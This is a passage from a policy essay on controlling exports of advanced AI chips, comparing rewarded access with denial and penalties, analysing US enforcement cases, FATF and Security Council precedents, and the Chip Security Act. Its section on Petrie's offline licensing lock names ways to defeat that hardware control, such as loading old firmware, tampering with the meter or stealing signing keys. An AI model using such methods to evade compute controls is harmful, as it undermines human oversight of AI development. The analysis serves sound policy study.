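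When a supplier sells chips at the market price, a successful promise brings in money, while cutting off a customer loses revenue. Baldwin's arithmetic still applies to subsidised access, and every sale has other drawbacks, such as the risk of misuse and delays to other customers' orders. But a supplier that charges for its rewards can afford to offer many more of them than one that gives them away.

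Rewards also make monitoring easier, because someone who hopes for a reward wants to prove that they deserve it, whereas someone who faces only threats benefits from hiding. Baldwin doesn't think this removes the need for surveillance, since a recipient may forge the proof. A supplier would still need its own evidence of where the chips are and how they are being used.

Rewards may also change a recipient's politics. Nincic, in *The Logic of Positive Engagement* (2006), distinguishes "trading carrots", given in return for a particular concession, from "catalytic carrots", which strengthen the people inside a country who benefit from good relations. A cloud industry built on licensed chips would have a strong reason to lobby its government against diversion. Nincic expects such effects mainly where a regime is losing its old supporters and needs new ones, so a supplier shouldn't count on these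 effects where the government is secure and hostile.

### Why chips suit rewards

A reward is a weak incentive if the recipient can buy the same thing elsewhere. Belfield compares AI chips with the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The most advanced AI chips also make up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips, so a supplier could withhold them without interfering with the trade in phones and laptops.

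Chips also lose their value quickly enough to be "hard to stockpile", as Belfield puts it, so a recipient must keep getting new ones. This helps with a problem that Drezner (1999), in *The trouble with carrots*, considers central to all bargains between states. The two sides rarely deliver at the same moment, and no court can make the second deliver once the first has. Supplying chips in yearly batches rather than all at once gives the recipient a continuing reason to comply, because it could lose the next batch. Drezner adds that international organisations make such bargains easier, since they bring the same governments together repeatedly and spread information about those that cheat.

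Some kinds of access make better rewards than others. Nincic cites Eileen Crumm's finding that goods the recipient uses up make the best long-term rewards, because the need for them returns. The weakest are machines that let the recipient copy the sender's industry. By that standard, rented computing is the best reward an AI supplier can offer, because the customer uses it up hour by hour. A chip lasts a few years, a lithography machine can produce chips for much longer, and model weights never wear out. Unless the recipient is waiting for the next model, the model tier of the invented agreement therefore gives the supplier the least leverage over the recipient, even though it looks like the biggest reward.

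Scher and colleagues make the same distinction in their draft treaty. Members could expect approval to buy chips from one another, but any transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the unanimous consent of an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. The council would have to consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. The drafters particularly fear that a country will join, build a chip industry with the members' help, and then withdraw.

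Chipmakers could benefit too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that if companies built tamper-resistant, auditable modules into their chips, governments might let them sell in markets that are now closed. The modules would let governments monitor the chips wherever they went. The paper suggests starting with subsidised chips for public health systems, farm advice and education, where this is politically easiest. It concedes that the hard part is persuading companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to take part before any law requires it.

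### When cheating stops paying

A small calculation shows how much losing future access can add to a penalty. Suppose a recipient could gain 10 units by diverting a batch of chips. The supplier has a 30 per cent chance of detecting the diversion, and the fine is 15 units. The recipient's expected loss is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 units, which is less than the gain of 10, so the recipient can expect to gain by cheating.

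If the supplier also ends all access when it detects a diversion, and the recipient values its future access at 25, the expected loss from cheating rises to 0.3 × (15 + 25) = 12. The recipient no longer gains by cheating, even though the supplier is no better at detecting it. With the fine alone, the supplier would have to raise the fine above 33 or detect more than two-thirds of diversions to get the same result. With the threat of ending access, it needs to detect only a little over a quarter. The supplier may also find it easier to withdraw access than to collect a fine, because a foreign government can refuse to pay but cannot force anyone to send it chips.

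The result depends on how long the recipient will need the supplier. Suppose the 25 consists of access worth 5 a year for five years, and the recipient stops needing imports once it can make equally good chips itself.

| Recipient's position | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Does cheating for a gain of 10 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces only the fine | 15 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Needs imports for all five years | 40 | 12 | No |
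| Own chips in four years | 35 | 10.5 | No, but only just |
| Own chips in three years | 30 | 9 | Yes |
| Own chips in one year | 20 | 6 | Yes |

Another supplier would have the same effect as a domestic industry. If a Gulf state could replace its American chips with Chinese ones of similar quality, it would lose little by breaking its agreement with Washington. Belfield wrote in 2024 that home-grown supply chains were years if not decades away. That still looks right for chips equal to Nvidia's best, but a recipient may accept weaker ones. If Chinese chips were good enough to replace 60 per cent of the value of imports, the access at stake would fall from 25 to 10, and the expected loss from cheating would be 7.5, again less than the gain. Rewards are therefore likely to work better on countries with no chip industry than on China, the country that worries American officials most.

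Credibility matters just as much. Suppose the recipient believes that the supplier would cut off only half of the cheats it catches, perhaps to protect its sales. The expected value of the access at stake is then 12.5, the expected loss is 8.25, and the recipient does better by cheating. The figures are the same if the supplier always punishes cheats but an honest recipient has only an even chance of keeping its access, because a new government might cancel the programme. Washington's recent policy changes give recipients reason to fear this. For its rewards to work, a supplier has to cut off cheats reliably and keep supplying honest recipients just as reliably.

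### Objections to paying for compliance

One objection is that access may be a poor reward if countries can already get AI without complying. Clare and colleagues raise a version of this when they warn that benefit sharing could be redundant. Markets already spread AI widely, and users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times. A country that can get a good model free will not admit inspectors to get a similar one. The objection is strong for ordinary models but weak for large clusters of new chips, which, unlike models, cannot be downloaded.

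The supplier might also reward conduct that was never in doubt. Many countries have no plans to train a dangerous model, so promising not to would change nothing they do. They would not, however, register every chip and open their data centres to foreigners without something in return. A sensible supplier would expect the easy promises anyway, and reward countries for providing this evidence that they are keeping them and for meeting other burdensome conditions.

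Rewards can also invite blackmail. Baldwin warns that someone known for buying off opponents gives others a reason to become opponents. He mentions the suggestion, perhaps made in jest, that poor countries had an incentive to keep a communist threat alive to qualify for American aid. A government today might tolerate a smuggling hub, or announce a reckless AI project, in the hope that Washington would reward it for stopping.

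The best protection is to publish the conditions and apply them to everyone. If access depends on a clean record, a country that starts to misbehave becomes less likely to get it. Separate bargains, such as those in the Gulf, offer less protection because each government learns that it can negotiate. Even published rules may be relaxed for a country with as much leverage as China has through its rare earths.

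The most serious objection is that a supplier may strengthen a country that later turns against it. O'Keefe himself warns that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips and models, and he wants benefits to be "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection". According to Drezner, this fear is a main reason governments seldom reward their adversaries. Before the First World War, for example, France refused to lend money to Germany. Drezner finds that a country that expects many conflicts with the supplier is paradoxically the most willing to accept a reward and the least likely to be offered one. He expects governments to try coercion on an adversary first and turn to rewards only if it fails.

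Advocates of rewards reply that a supplier can choose benefits that expire and control how much a recipient accumulates. The MIRI treaty would let the Executive Council cap yearly chip production so that no member could build up a large reserve. Under the exit terms in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a departing member must give 12 months' notice and cooperate with any steps the coalition takes during that time to ensure that it does not keep the means to develop superintelligence.

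A country that is leaving in order to build a forbidden model has little reason to honour that last duty. North Korea, for example, left the NPT and built nuclear weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly describes shared export controls as hard to secure against a member that later decides to break the agreement. The ageing of chips also offers little protection against a quick violation, because the 50,000 H100s in the hypothetical agreement could train a forbidden model within days, years before they became obsolete.

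The supplier can limit this danger by assessing, before each delivery, what the recipient could do with everything it already has in the time it would take others to respond. A country that might turn hostile could rent computing power for several years before it received any chips. Renting would make the reward less attractive, especially to a government that wants to be independent of foreign cloud providers, but the supplier could end the service on the day it found a violation.

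## The case for denying access and punishing violations

Many people in Washington oppose even the compromise of letting a country whose trustworthiness is in doubt rent chips before it owns any. They would keep the most advanced chips and models away from rivals, above all China, and punish anyone who helps a rival get around the ban. The United States followed roughly this policy from 2022 until the rule of January 2026, with what Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls a "blanket presumption of denial" for high-end AI chips.

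By December 2026 Congress was close to writing part of the policy into law. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang of Nvidia about the smuggling of its chips into China. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said, "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed ..." (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed the sales on people who stood to make money from them.

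*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026) reports that Scott agreed the same day to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which was the last approval they needed. The main one, Senator Jim Banks's AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, already exceeds the limits in the January rule, so the ban would mostly stop the administration from relaxing those limits. In January the House voted 369 to 22 to bring remote access under export law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

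Some research institutes take a similar position. *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*, from the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, treats chips as a proliferation problem and calls for strong export controls, compulsory location checks and better enforcement. It also recommends that the United States develop offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals from starting high-risk AI projects. The recommendations draw on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang.

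### Why supporters would not sell

Scott and Warren argue mainly from national security, but there is a more general case against selling. A supplier that regrets a sale can cancel the next delivery but cannot easily get the chips back. The recipient also chooses when to break the agreement, and the best time is just after a large delivery, when it has the most chips and the longest wait before it needs more. Delivering chips in small batches makes this less tempting but does not remove the problem.

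Access also builds the capability that the agreement is meant to limit. The 75,000 H200s that the US government approved for Alibaba alone could perform 10^25 operations, the training limit in the invented agreement, in about four days. Inspectors might catch such a run, but they would have much more trouble detecting substitution. If a country's hospitals and banks switch to imported chips, the army can take the domestic chips they used before, while the recipient still uses every imported chip as promised.

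Rewards also become less effective over time. If Baldwin is right that people measure a reward against what they expected, a supplier has to keep raising its offer to get the same effect. The supplier's companies also come to depend on the sales, and a firm like Nvidia, with billions of dollars at stake, has good reason to lobby against cutting off the customer. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), Warren accused the administration of failing to enforce its chip controls.

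Denial also has drawbacks. A country that receives nothing cannot be threatened with losing future access, the threat that made cheating unprofitable in the earlier calculation. It also has no reason to admit inspectors, so the supplier has to rely on customs officers, informers and spies. And denial encourages the rival to build its own chips. Supporters can answer that China is doing this anyway, and Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200s suggests they are right. Losing inspections seems the more serious drawback, but only if the rival would have accepted them, and nothing in the H200 sales suggests that China would.

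### What American law can do to a violator

Since the rival has no access to lose, most penalties have to fall on the people and companies that supply it. According to *Penalties*, a summary from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the bureau can fine a violator $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. The $374,474 figure dates from January 2025 and rises with inflation.

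For a trading company, losing its export rights can be worse than a fine. A person or company under a denial order may not take part in any deal that falls under American export rules, and nobody else may join them in such a deal. To stop a violation that is under way or about to happen, the bureau can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 180 days and is renewable. After a criminal conviction, a denial can last ten years.

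The bureau can also put a company on the Entity List. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has been on it since 2020, so anyone selling it goods covered by American export rules needs specific permission, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million for Unlicensed Transfers to China's SMIC* (2026) explains. In its annual report, BIS counts 142 additions to the list in 2025 and about $324 million in penalties, up from about $16 million the year before.

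Listing a company does not stop every supplier. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $253 million for sending machines to SMIC through South Korea. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the sales. The bureau also denied the company export rights for three years but suspended the denial, provided the company pays on time and completes two audits, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. A suspended penalty like this is useful because the company still has something to lose after the case closes.

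Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* reports that David Peters, who heads export enforcement at the bureau, considers even the maximum fines too low. A smuggler who makes a profit of 50 cents on every dollar's worth of servers comes out ahead on average unless the chance of paying the maximum fine is above one in four. A shell company with no assets won't pay at all, which is one reason prison terms matter.

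A recent case involved servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor, and two other people linked to the company with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* that another defendant, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges.

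According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, almost two and a half years before the charges. Any servers that reached China could be used throughout that time, and a conviction does not recover them. Prosecution may deter future smugglers, but it is far too slow to interrupt a training run.

### How much one alarm proves

Inspectors under an access agreement have to act on evidence such as an odd power reading or an unresponsive chip, which is weaker than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. Even with good instruments, most alarms may be false.

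Suppose an agency checks 1,000 data centres, of which 10 are cheating. Its check catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest sites. It therefore flags 9 cheats, but also about 50 of the 990 honest sites, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged sites are cheating. The agency then runs a second, independent check on the flagged sites, and a third on those flagged again. Each is as accurate as the first.

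| Checks failed | Cheats | Honest sites | Share that are cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Two | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Three | 7.3 | 0.1 | 98% |

An agency that expelled recipients at the first alarm would punish five or six honest sites for every cheat. If it waited for three alarms, it would punish an honest site only about once in eight rounds of checks, but it would leave almost three of the ten cheats unpunished. Stepped penalties ease this trade-off because the agency can respond mildly to a weak suspicion and keep severe penalties until it has more evidence.

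The result depends heavily on the checks being independent. A site with an unusual cooling system, for example, might produce a strange power reading every time. If half of the false alarms have a cause that also produces a false alarm in the second check, only about 24 per cent of the sites that fail twice are cheating, instead of 77 per cent. A visit is therefore a better follow-up to a power reading than another power reading.

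A single alarm is also more reliable when cheating is more common. If 100 of the 1,000 sites were cheating, an alarm would be correct two times out of three. An inspectorate could therefore reasonably move faster against a recipient with a bad record.

### A penalty ladder for the invented agreement

The table below extends the three penalties in the invented agreement into a full ladder of penalties. It assumes an inspectorate that belongs to neither government and a five-member review panel, with two members from each side and a chair both accept.

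| Step | What leads to it | Who decides | How access returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | One alarm or a late declaration | Inspectorate | A good answer within seven days closes the case |
| Extra inspection | A poor answer, or none | Inspectorate | A clean inspection closes the case |
| Frozen deliveries | A second independent alarm, or missing chips | Inspectorate for 90 days; after that, the panel | Inspectors account for every chip |
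| Lower tier | A third independent alarm, or a second freeze within two years | Panel | Two years without a violation |
| Expulsion | A grave and deliberate violation, such as passing on the model | Supplier government, after a finding by the panel | A new application for the rental tier after five years |
| Joint sanctions | Continued violations after expulsion | All governments that supply chips or chipmaking equipment | Suspension once inspectors confirm that the violations have ended |

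A recipient that commits a grave violation can move straight to a higher step. The inspectorate's 90-day freeze, like the bureau's temporary denial orders, lets officials act for a limited time before they have full proof. Failing to respond counts against a recipient, because otherwise it could stall at every step. The rental tier is the lowest, so the panel would penalize a recipient already in it by cutting its quota.

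Every penalty can be reversed, because a recipient that has permanently lost all access has no further reason to comply and nothing to lose by using its remaining chips however it likes.

The ladder has two weak points. First, it is slow. A query and an inspection could easily take three weeks, while 50,000 H100s can pass the training limit in six days. Inspectors who suspect a forbidden run would therefore need the right to ask for a pause at once and to treat a refusal as grounds for a freeze. Second, even expulsion leaves the recipient with its chips and model weights.

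### The money-laundering lists and the Security Council

Two existing systems for pressuring governments show how much depends on who decides. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body with 40 members that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority describes the FATF's step-by-step process in *How the FATF lists and de-lists countries* (2025).

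Other members review a country's defences against illicit finance. If they find serious gaps, the country has a year to work on them. If it makes too little progress, it makes a high-level political commitment to complete an agreed action plan and goes on what outsiders call the grey list. After it completes the plan, experts visit to check that the reforms work, and the members decide by consensus whether to remove it from the list.

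Formally, the grey list is a mild penalty. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) only encourages governments to take the information into account, and does not call for extra checks on customers from the listed countries. The black list is harsher. In October 2026 it contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The FATF asks for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only closer checks for Myanmar.

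The black list takes effect through national law. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that British firms must apply extra checks to any customer established in a black-listed country. When the FATF adds a country, this duty extends to customers there without a new vote in Parliament. Supplier governments could likewise write export laws for chips under which a recipient's tier determines what their companies may sell to it.

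According to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence service, the FATF had reviewed 137 countries and jurisdictions by October 2024 and publicly named 112 of them. Of those, 85 had made the necessary reforms and left the process. Some might have reformed anyway, but the record is still encouraging.

The FATF also gives countries extra time. All deadlines had expired for Bulgaria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in October 2025, yet the FATF kept both on the grey list rather than moving them to the black list, and both came off a year later. Syria, however, was still on the grey list in 2025, even though the FATF had decided in 2014 that it had completed its plan, because the security situation prevented the visit needed to confirm its reforms. A recipient of chips could get stuck in the same way if inspectors could not reach its data centres.

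This patience suits banking laws, which change slowly and in public. It would be dangerous with a cluster that can complete a forbidden run within a week. The black list also has not changed the behavior of North Korea, which is already used to isolation.

The most serious nuclear cases can go to the UN Security Council. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency report to its director general, who passes suspected violations to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The Board normally decides by majority. If it finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the country to the Council, which can order sanctions that bind every UN member. Sanctions need nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them.

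The results have depended on politics. The Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The Board reported Syria in 2011 over a suspected secret reactor, but Russia and China were opposed and the Council took no action. A veto can also end existing monitoring. In 2024 Russia used one to shut down the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions on North Korea.

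The veto would be an even bigger obstacle to enforcing an AI agreement. China, the main target of American chip controls, and the United States, the main supplier, are both permanent members of the Security Council, and neither would let the Council punish it.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran partly solved this problem by reversing the default. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a single veto could defeat that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned, although Russia and China disputed the legality of this. The joint sanctions in the ladder could work the same way, taking effect after 30 days unless two-thirds of the supplier governments voted to stop them. An ally of the violator could not then block the sanctions alone and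 would have to win over most of the other governments.

### Offline licensing

All these penalties leave the installed chips running. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a way to reach them. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a fresh licence from a regulator:

1. The regulator writes a licence for one particular chip. The licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret key.
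2. When the chip starts up, its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) checks the signature and both numbers. The licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before.
3. If everything matches, the chip records the licence number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip works.
5. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.

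The owner can carry the licence file to the chip, so the chip needs no internet connection. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 about a week. The penalty is automatic once the regulator stops issuing licences. The regulator doesn't need to enter the building or get the violator's government to cooperate.

Petrie's paper presents a design but no prototype or trial attack. He estimates that engineers could build a rough version in three months and a more robust one in six, and deliver it as a firmware update to chips that already have the right security features. Nvidia's documentation implies that the H100 has them, although it is unclear how much secure memory is left for recording used licences. Owners of chips already sold would have to install the update, and Petrie suggests making installation a condition of easy approval for future purchases.

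Petrie also describes ways to defeat the lock. An owner might load older firmware that lacks it, tamper with the meter's wiring, or stockpile licences. Someone who stole the regulator's key could generate licences, and someone who stole the chipmaker's key could sign firmware that does not require them. Petrie concedes that a firmware lock cannot withstand every physical attack, but expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. These obstacles would hinder a smuggling ring more than a state with its own chip industry, which would have both the equipment and the time to practise.

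A working lock would weaken the case for denying access, because the supplier could disable chips after shipping them. Petrie expects chipmakers to be interested in the lock if it lets them sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. The lock would not stop countries from substituting chips they make themselves, since those chips would not have it.

The lock could also shut down honest operators. If the regulator stopped licences at the first alarm, about 50 honest data centres in the example above would shut down along with 9 cheats, and any hospital that depended on them would lose service. A fault at the licensing office could shut down every licensed data centre. Longer licences would protect against such accidents but would also give a cheat more time. Petrie's sample licence would keep an honest owner's chips running through an outage of several days, but it would also last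 long enough for 50,000 H100s to finish the forbidden run.

It is harder to guard against a political shutdown, in which a supplier lets a whole country's licences lapse during a trade dispute, whether or not anyone there has broken a promise. Petrie suggests requiring every licence to be signed by several regulators, or by a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. Suppose the supplier, the recipient and a neutral agency each held a key, and any two could sign a licence. Neither government could then shut the chips down or keep them running on its own, and the agency would decide whenever they disagreed. The supplier would have to give up sole control of chips it was nervous about selling, and the recipient would have to accept that two foreign bodies could together switch off its data centres.

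## The case against monitored access

Petrie's lock would require a great deal from both chipmakers and importing governments. Many of them object even to much milder measures, including a simple check of a chip's location. The chipmakers expect such checks to weaken their products and drive away customers. The governments fear depending on a supplier that can watch them and cut them off.

### Chipmakers and the Chip Security Act

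The American dispute is mostly about the Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group in Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling. By December 2026 it was part of the House's annual defence bill, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). A House committee's version from March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for every advanced chip that goes abroad. The department could choose on-site audits, company certifications, or location checks in which the chip responds to a signal from a server.

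The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls these mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warns that they could undermine foreign trust in American chips. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, doubts that knowing a chip's location is worth much, since a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. He also expects smugglers to fake the location signals, leaving honest companies with the costs and false alarms. He prefers stricter customer vetting, oversight of resellers and monitoring of cloud services.

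A chip's presence in a forbidden country is a violation whoever is using it, though Hoefer is right that its location does not identify the user. Faking the location is easiest when the check relies on internet addresses. It is harder when the server times the chip's reply, because a relay adds delay.

Trade associations also object that many data centres have no internet connection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that such sites could use on-site audits instead. It also describes the objection that the technology is untested as a catch-22, since the associations oppose the deployment that would test it. Prototypes already run on H100s, but that is far from working on millions of chips whose owners may want to cheat. The associations' concern about testing is therefore reasonable, but a gradual rollout could address it.

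The industry is also divided. NBC News reported in June 2026 that a group of companies had signed a letter supporting the bill. One of them, GeoComply, sells location checks and so stands to gain from the bill.

Others think the bill requires too little. Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that it provides for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise visits. An owner who knows the date can move chips back into the building before the inspectors arrive.

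### Nvidia's changing position

When the bill appeared in 2025, Jensen Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. That August, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a built-in off-switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because anyone who gained control of it could disable chips in hospitals or air-traffic systems. The post cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip designed to give the government access to private messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and users distrusted it. Nvidia did accept optional software that the customer controls.

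Nvidia was apparently more confident about tracking in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips and co-sponsors the bill, described the conversations to MIT Technology Review in November 2026. He said Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put anything in writing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the account depends on one supporter of the bill. It is plausible, though, because Nvidia already had a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could show which country a chip was in.

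On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to face questions in Congress, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that the Bureau of Industry and Security uses its records in audits. Three days later Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

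It is now hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but these customers can no longer choose whether to use the software. Like the November rule, the requirement treats foreign companies more strictly than American ones, whatever their record.

### The backdoor dispute with China

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors, or hidden ways around security, in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. In its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips and that unnamed American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents, but the notice did not identify a specific flaw in the H20. That evening Nvidia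 told a Chinese newspaper that its chips had no backdoors and that nobody could use them to gain remote access or control.

A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and the likely maximum fine of 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, would have been trivial for Nvidia. The greater danger was a formal security review. After the American memory maker Micron failed one in 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using its products. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had urged a range of companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

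Beijing also wants to promote its own chips, so the complaint was probably about more than security. But it had some basis in American policy. Days after the summons, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips for better tracking, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Foster's original plan went further and would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported in 2025. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip.

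Even if Nvidia's denial was true of the H20, buyers could not rely on it for later chips or software updates, because Congress could require Nvidia to add what it had previously refused to build.

### A supplier that can cut off its friends

American allies have a similar worry. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost it days later, when Washington barred foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were all American. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that this volatility harms security as well as business, because keeping out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the cooperation needed in a shared crisis. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that "allied and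 non-US users can lose access to a frontier model overnight".

The order applied to all foreigners, whatever their conduct, and recipients who might lose access even if they behave well have less reason not to cheat. On the earlier figures, the threat of losing access deters a recipient only if it thinks behaving well gives it at least a 73 per cent chance of keeping that access, since 0.3 × (15 + 25 × 0.73) is about 10, the gain from cheating. A supplier that seems likely to cut off one honest customer in three would therefore not deter cheating.

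Warnings had come before June. ORF Middle East, part of India's Observer Research Foundation, wrote that the White House had blocked Anthropic's plan to expand access to an earlier Mythos model from about 50 organisations to 120. Germany's central bank publicly called for European access but could not compel an American company to grant it. In May a Singaporean minister advised parliament not to assume "that we will always have early access to every frontier model".

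### What the critics would use instead

Making chips at home gives a country the most independence, but almost none can do it. China is trying, and few others have the money or engineers. Many governments are starting with models instead. RUSI mentions a plan by a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". It also mentions an EU package to support European AI tools and infrastructure. If these models run on American-designed chips, the US government will still have a say in how many chips are available to run them.

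Open-weight models are quicker and cheaper to adopt, and nobody can recall them once they are downloaded. DeepSeek's V4, a Chinese model released in April 2026, cost about a seventh as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to ORF Middle East. The US government's testers put it about eight months behind the American frontier. ORF Middle East considers such models good enough for most business tasks. But the developer keeps the training data and methods secret, so users cannot rule out hidden weaknesses. The developer also may not publish its next model. ORF Middle East therefore describes the choice as between "two kinds of dependencies".

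It recommends that countries keep the ability to switch suppliers, usually by dealing with several. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10 per cent chance of cutting a country off in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 per cent. If both are subject to the same government, one order can stop them both, and the chance may be close to 10 per cent. Nvidia, AMD and the big American cloud companies are all subject to the American government. A more independent second supplier would probably be Chinese, and ORF Middle East expects countries that adopt Chinese models widely to come under greater American scrutiny.

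A treaty could guarantee access, but the strength of the guarantee would depend on the wording. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, does not oblige any particular country to sell a reactor to a particular buyer. An AI treaty would have to specify quantities and delivery dates to offer a stronger guarantee. Even then the supplier could withdraw, although leaving a treaty is usually slower and more public than changing a licensing rule.

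Domestically made chips, open models and second suppliers all reduce what a recipient would lose by cheating. A supplier that wants to keep its leverage therefore has a reason to meet some of the critics' demands.

### Tracking without an off-switch

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that tracking does not have to disable chips. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a location check would place a chip within about 50 miles without revealing what it was computing, and a chip that moved would keep working. Companies would hold the data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This answers the Clipper comparison well, because the Clipper Chip gave access to the content of messages.

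However, the fund overstates its case when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" off-switches. Under the clause it quotes, nothing in the bill should be read as requiring them, so a chipmaker could still add one voluntarily, and a later law like Foster's could require one.

An access agreement could contain a real prohibition. The supplier could also publish the tracking software, let the recipient's engineers examine each update before installing it, and have a neutral body run the servers. Fleet Intelligence is already available as an open-source project, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). These measures would make a secret switch in the software much harder to hide, but they would not rule out one built into the chip's circuits, which would be very difficult for a buyer to inspect. The supplier would also give up the fast remedy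 that Petrie's lock provides.

Supporters also argue that tracking would allow more exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that without it, a government must either restrict sales to whole regions with smuggling problems or tolerate the smuggling. Richard Rudometkin, head of sales at an Illinois computer company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the November rule risked "vilifying an entire region" and burdened customers who had already passed screening. But he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get chips.

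Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* predicts the opposite, that tracking will make buyers doubt American suppliers and look elsewhere. It favors giving export enforcement more money and staff instead. Both effects are possible. Buyers of large clusters have few good alternatives now, so most would probably accept tracking in return for quicker approval. But if officials treated tracked chips no more generously than others, tracking would only burden buyers.

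### Commitments that bind the supplier

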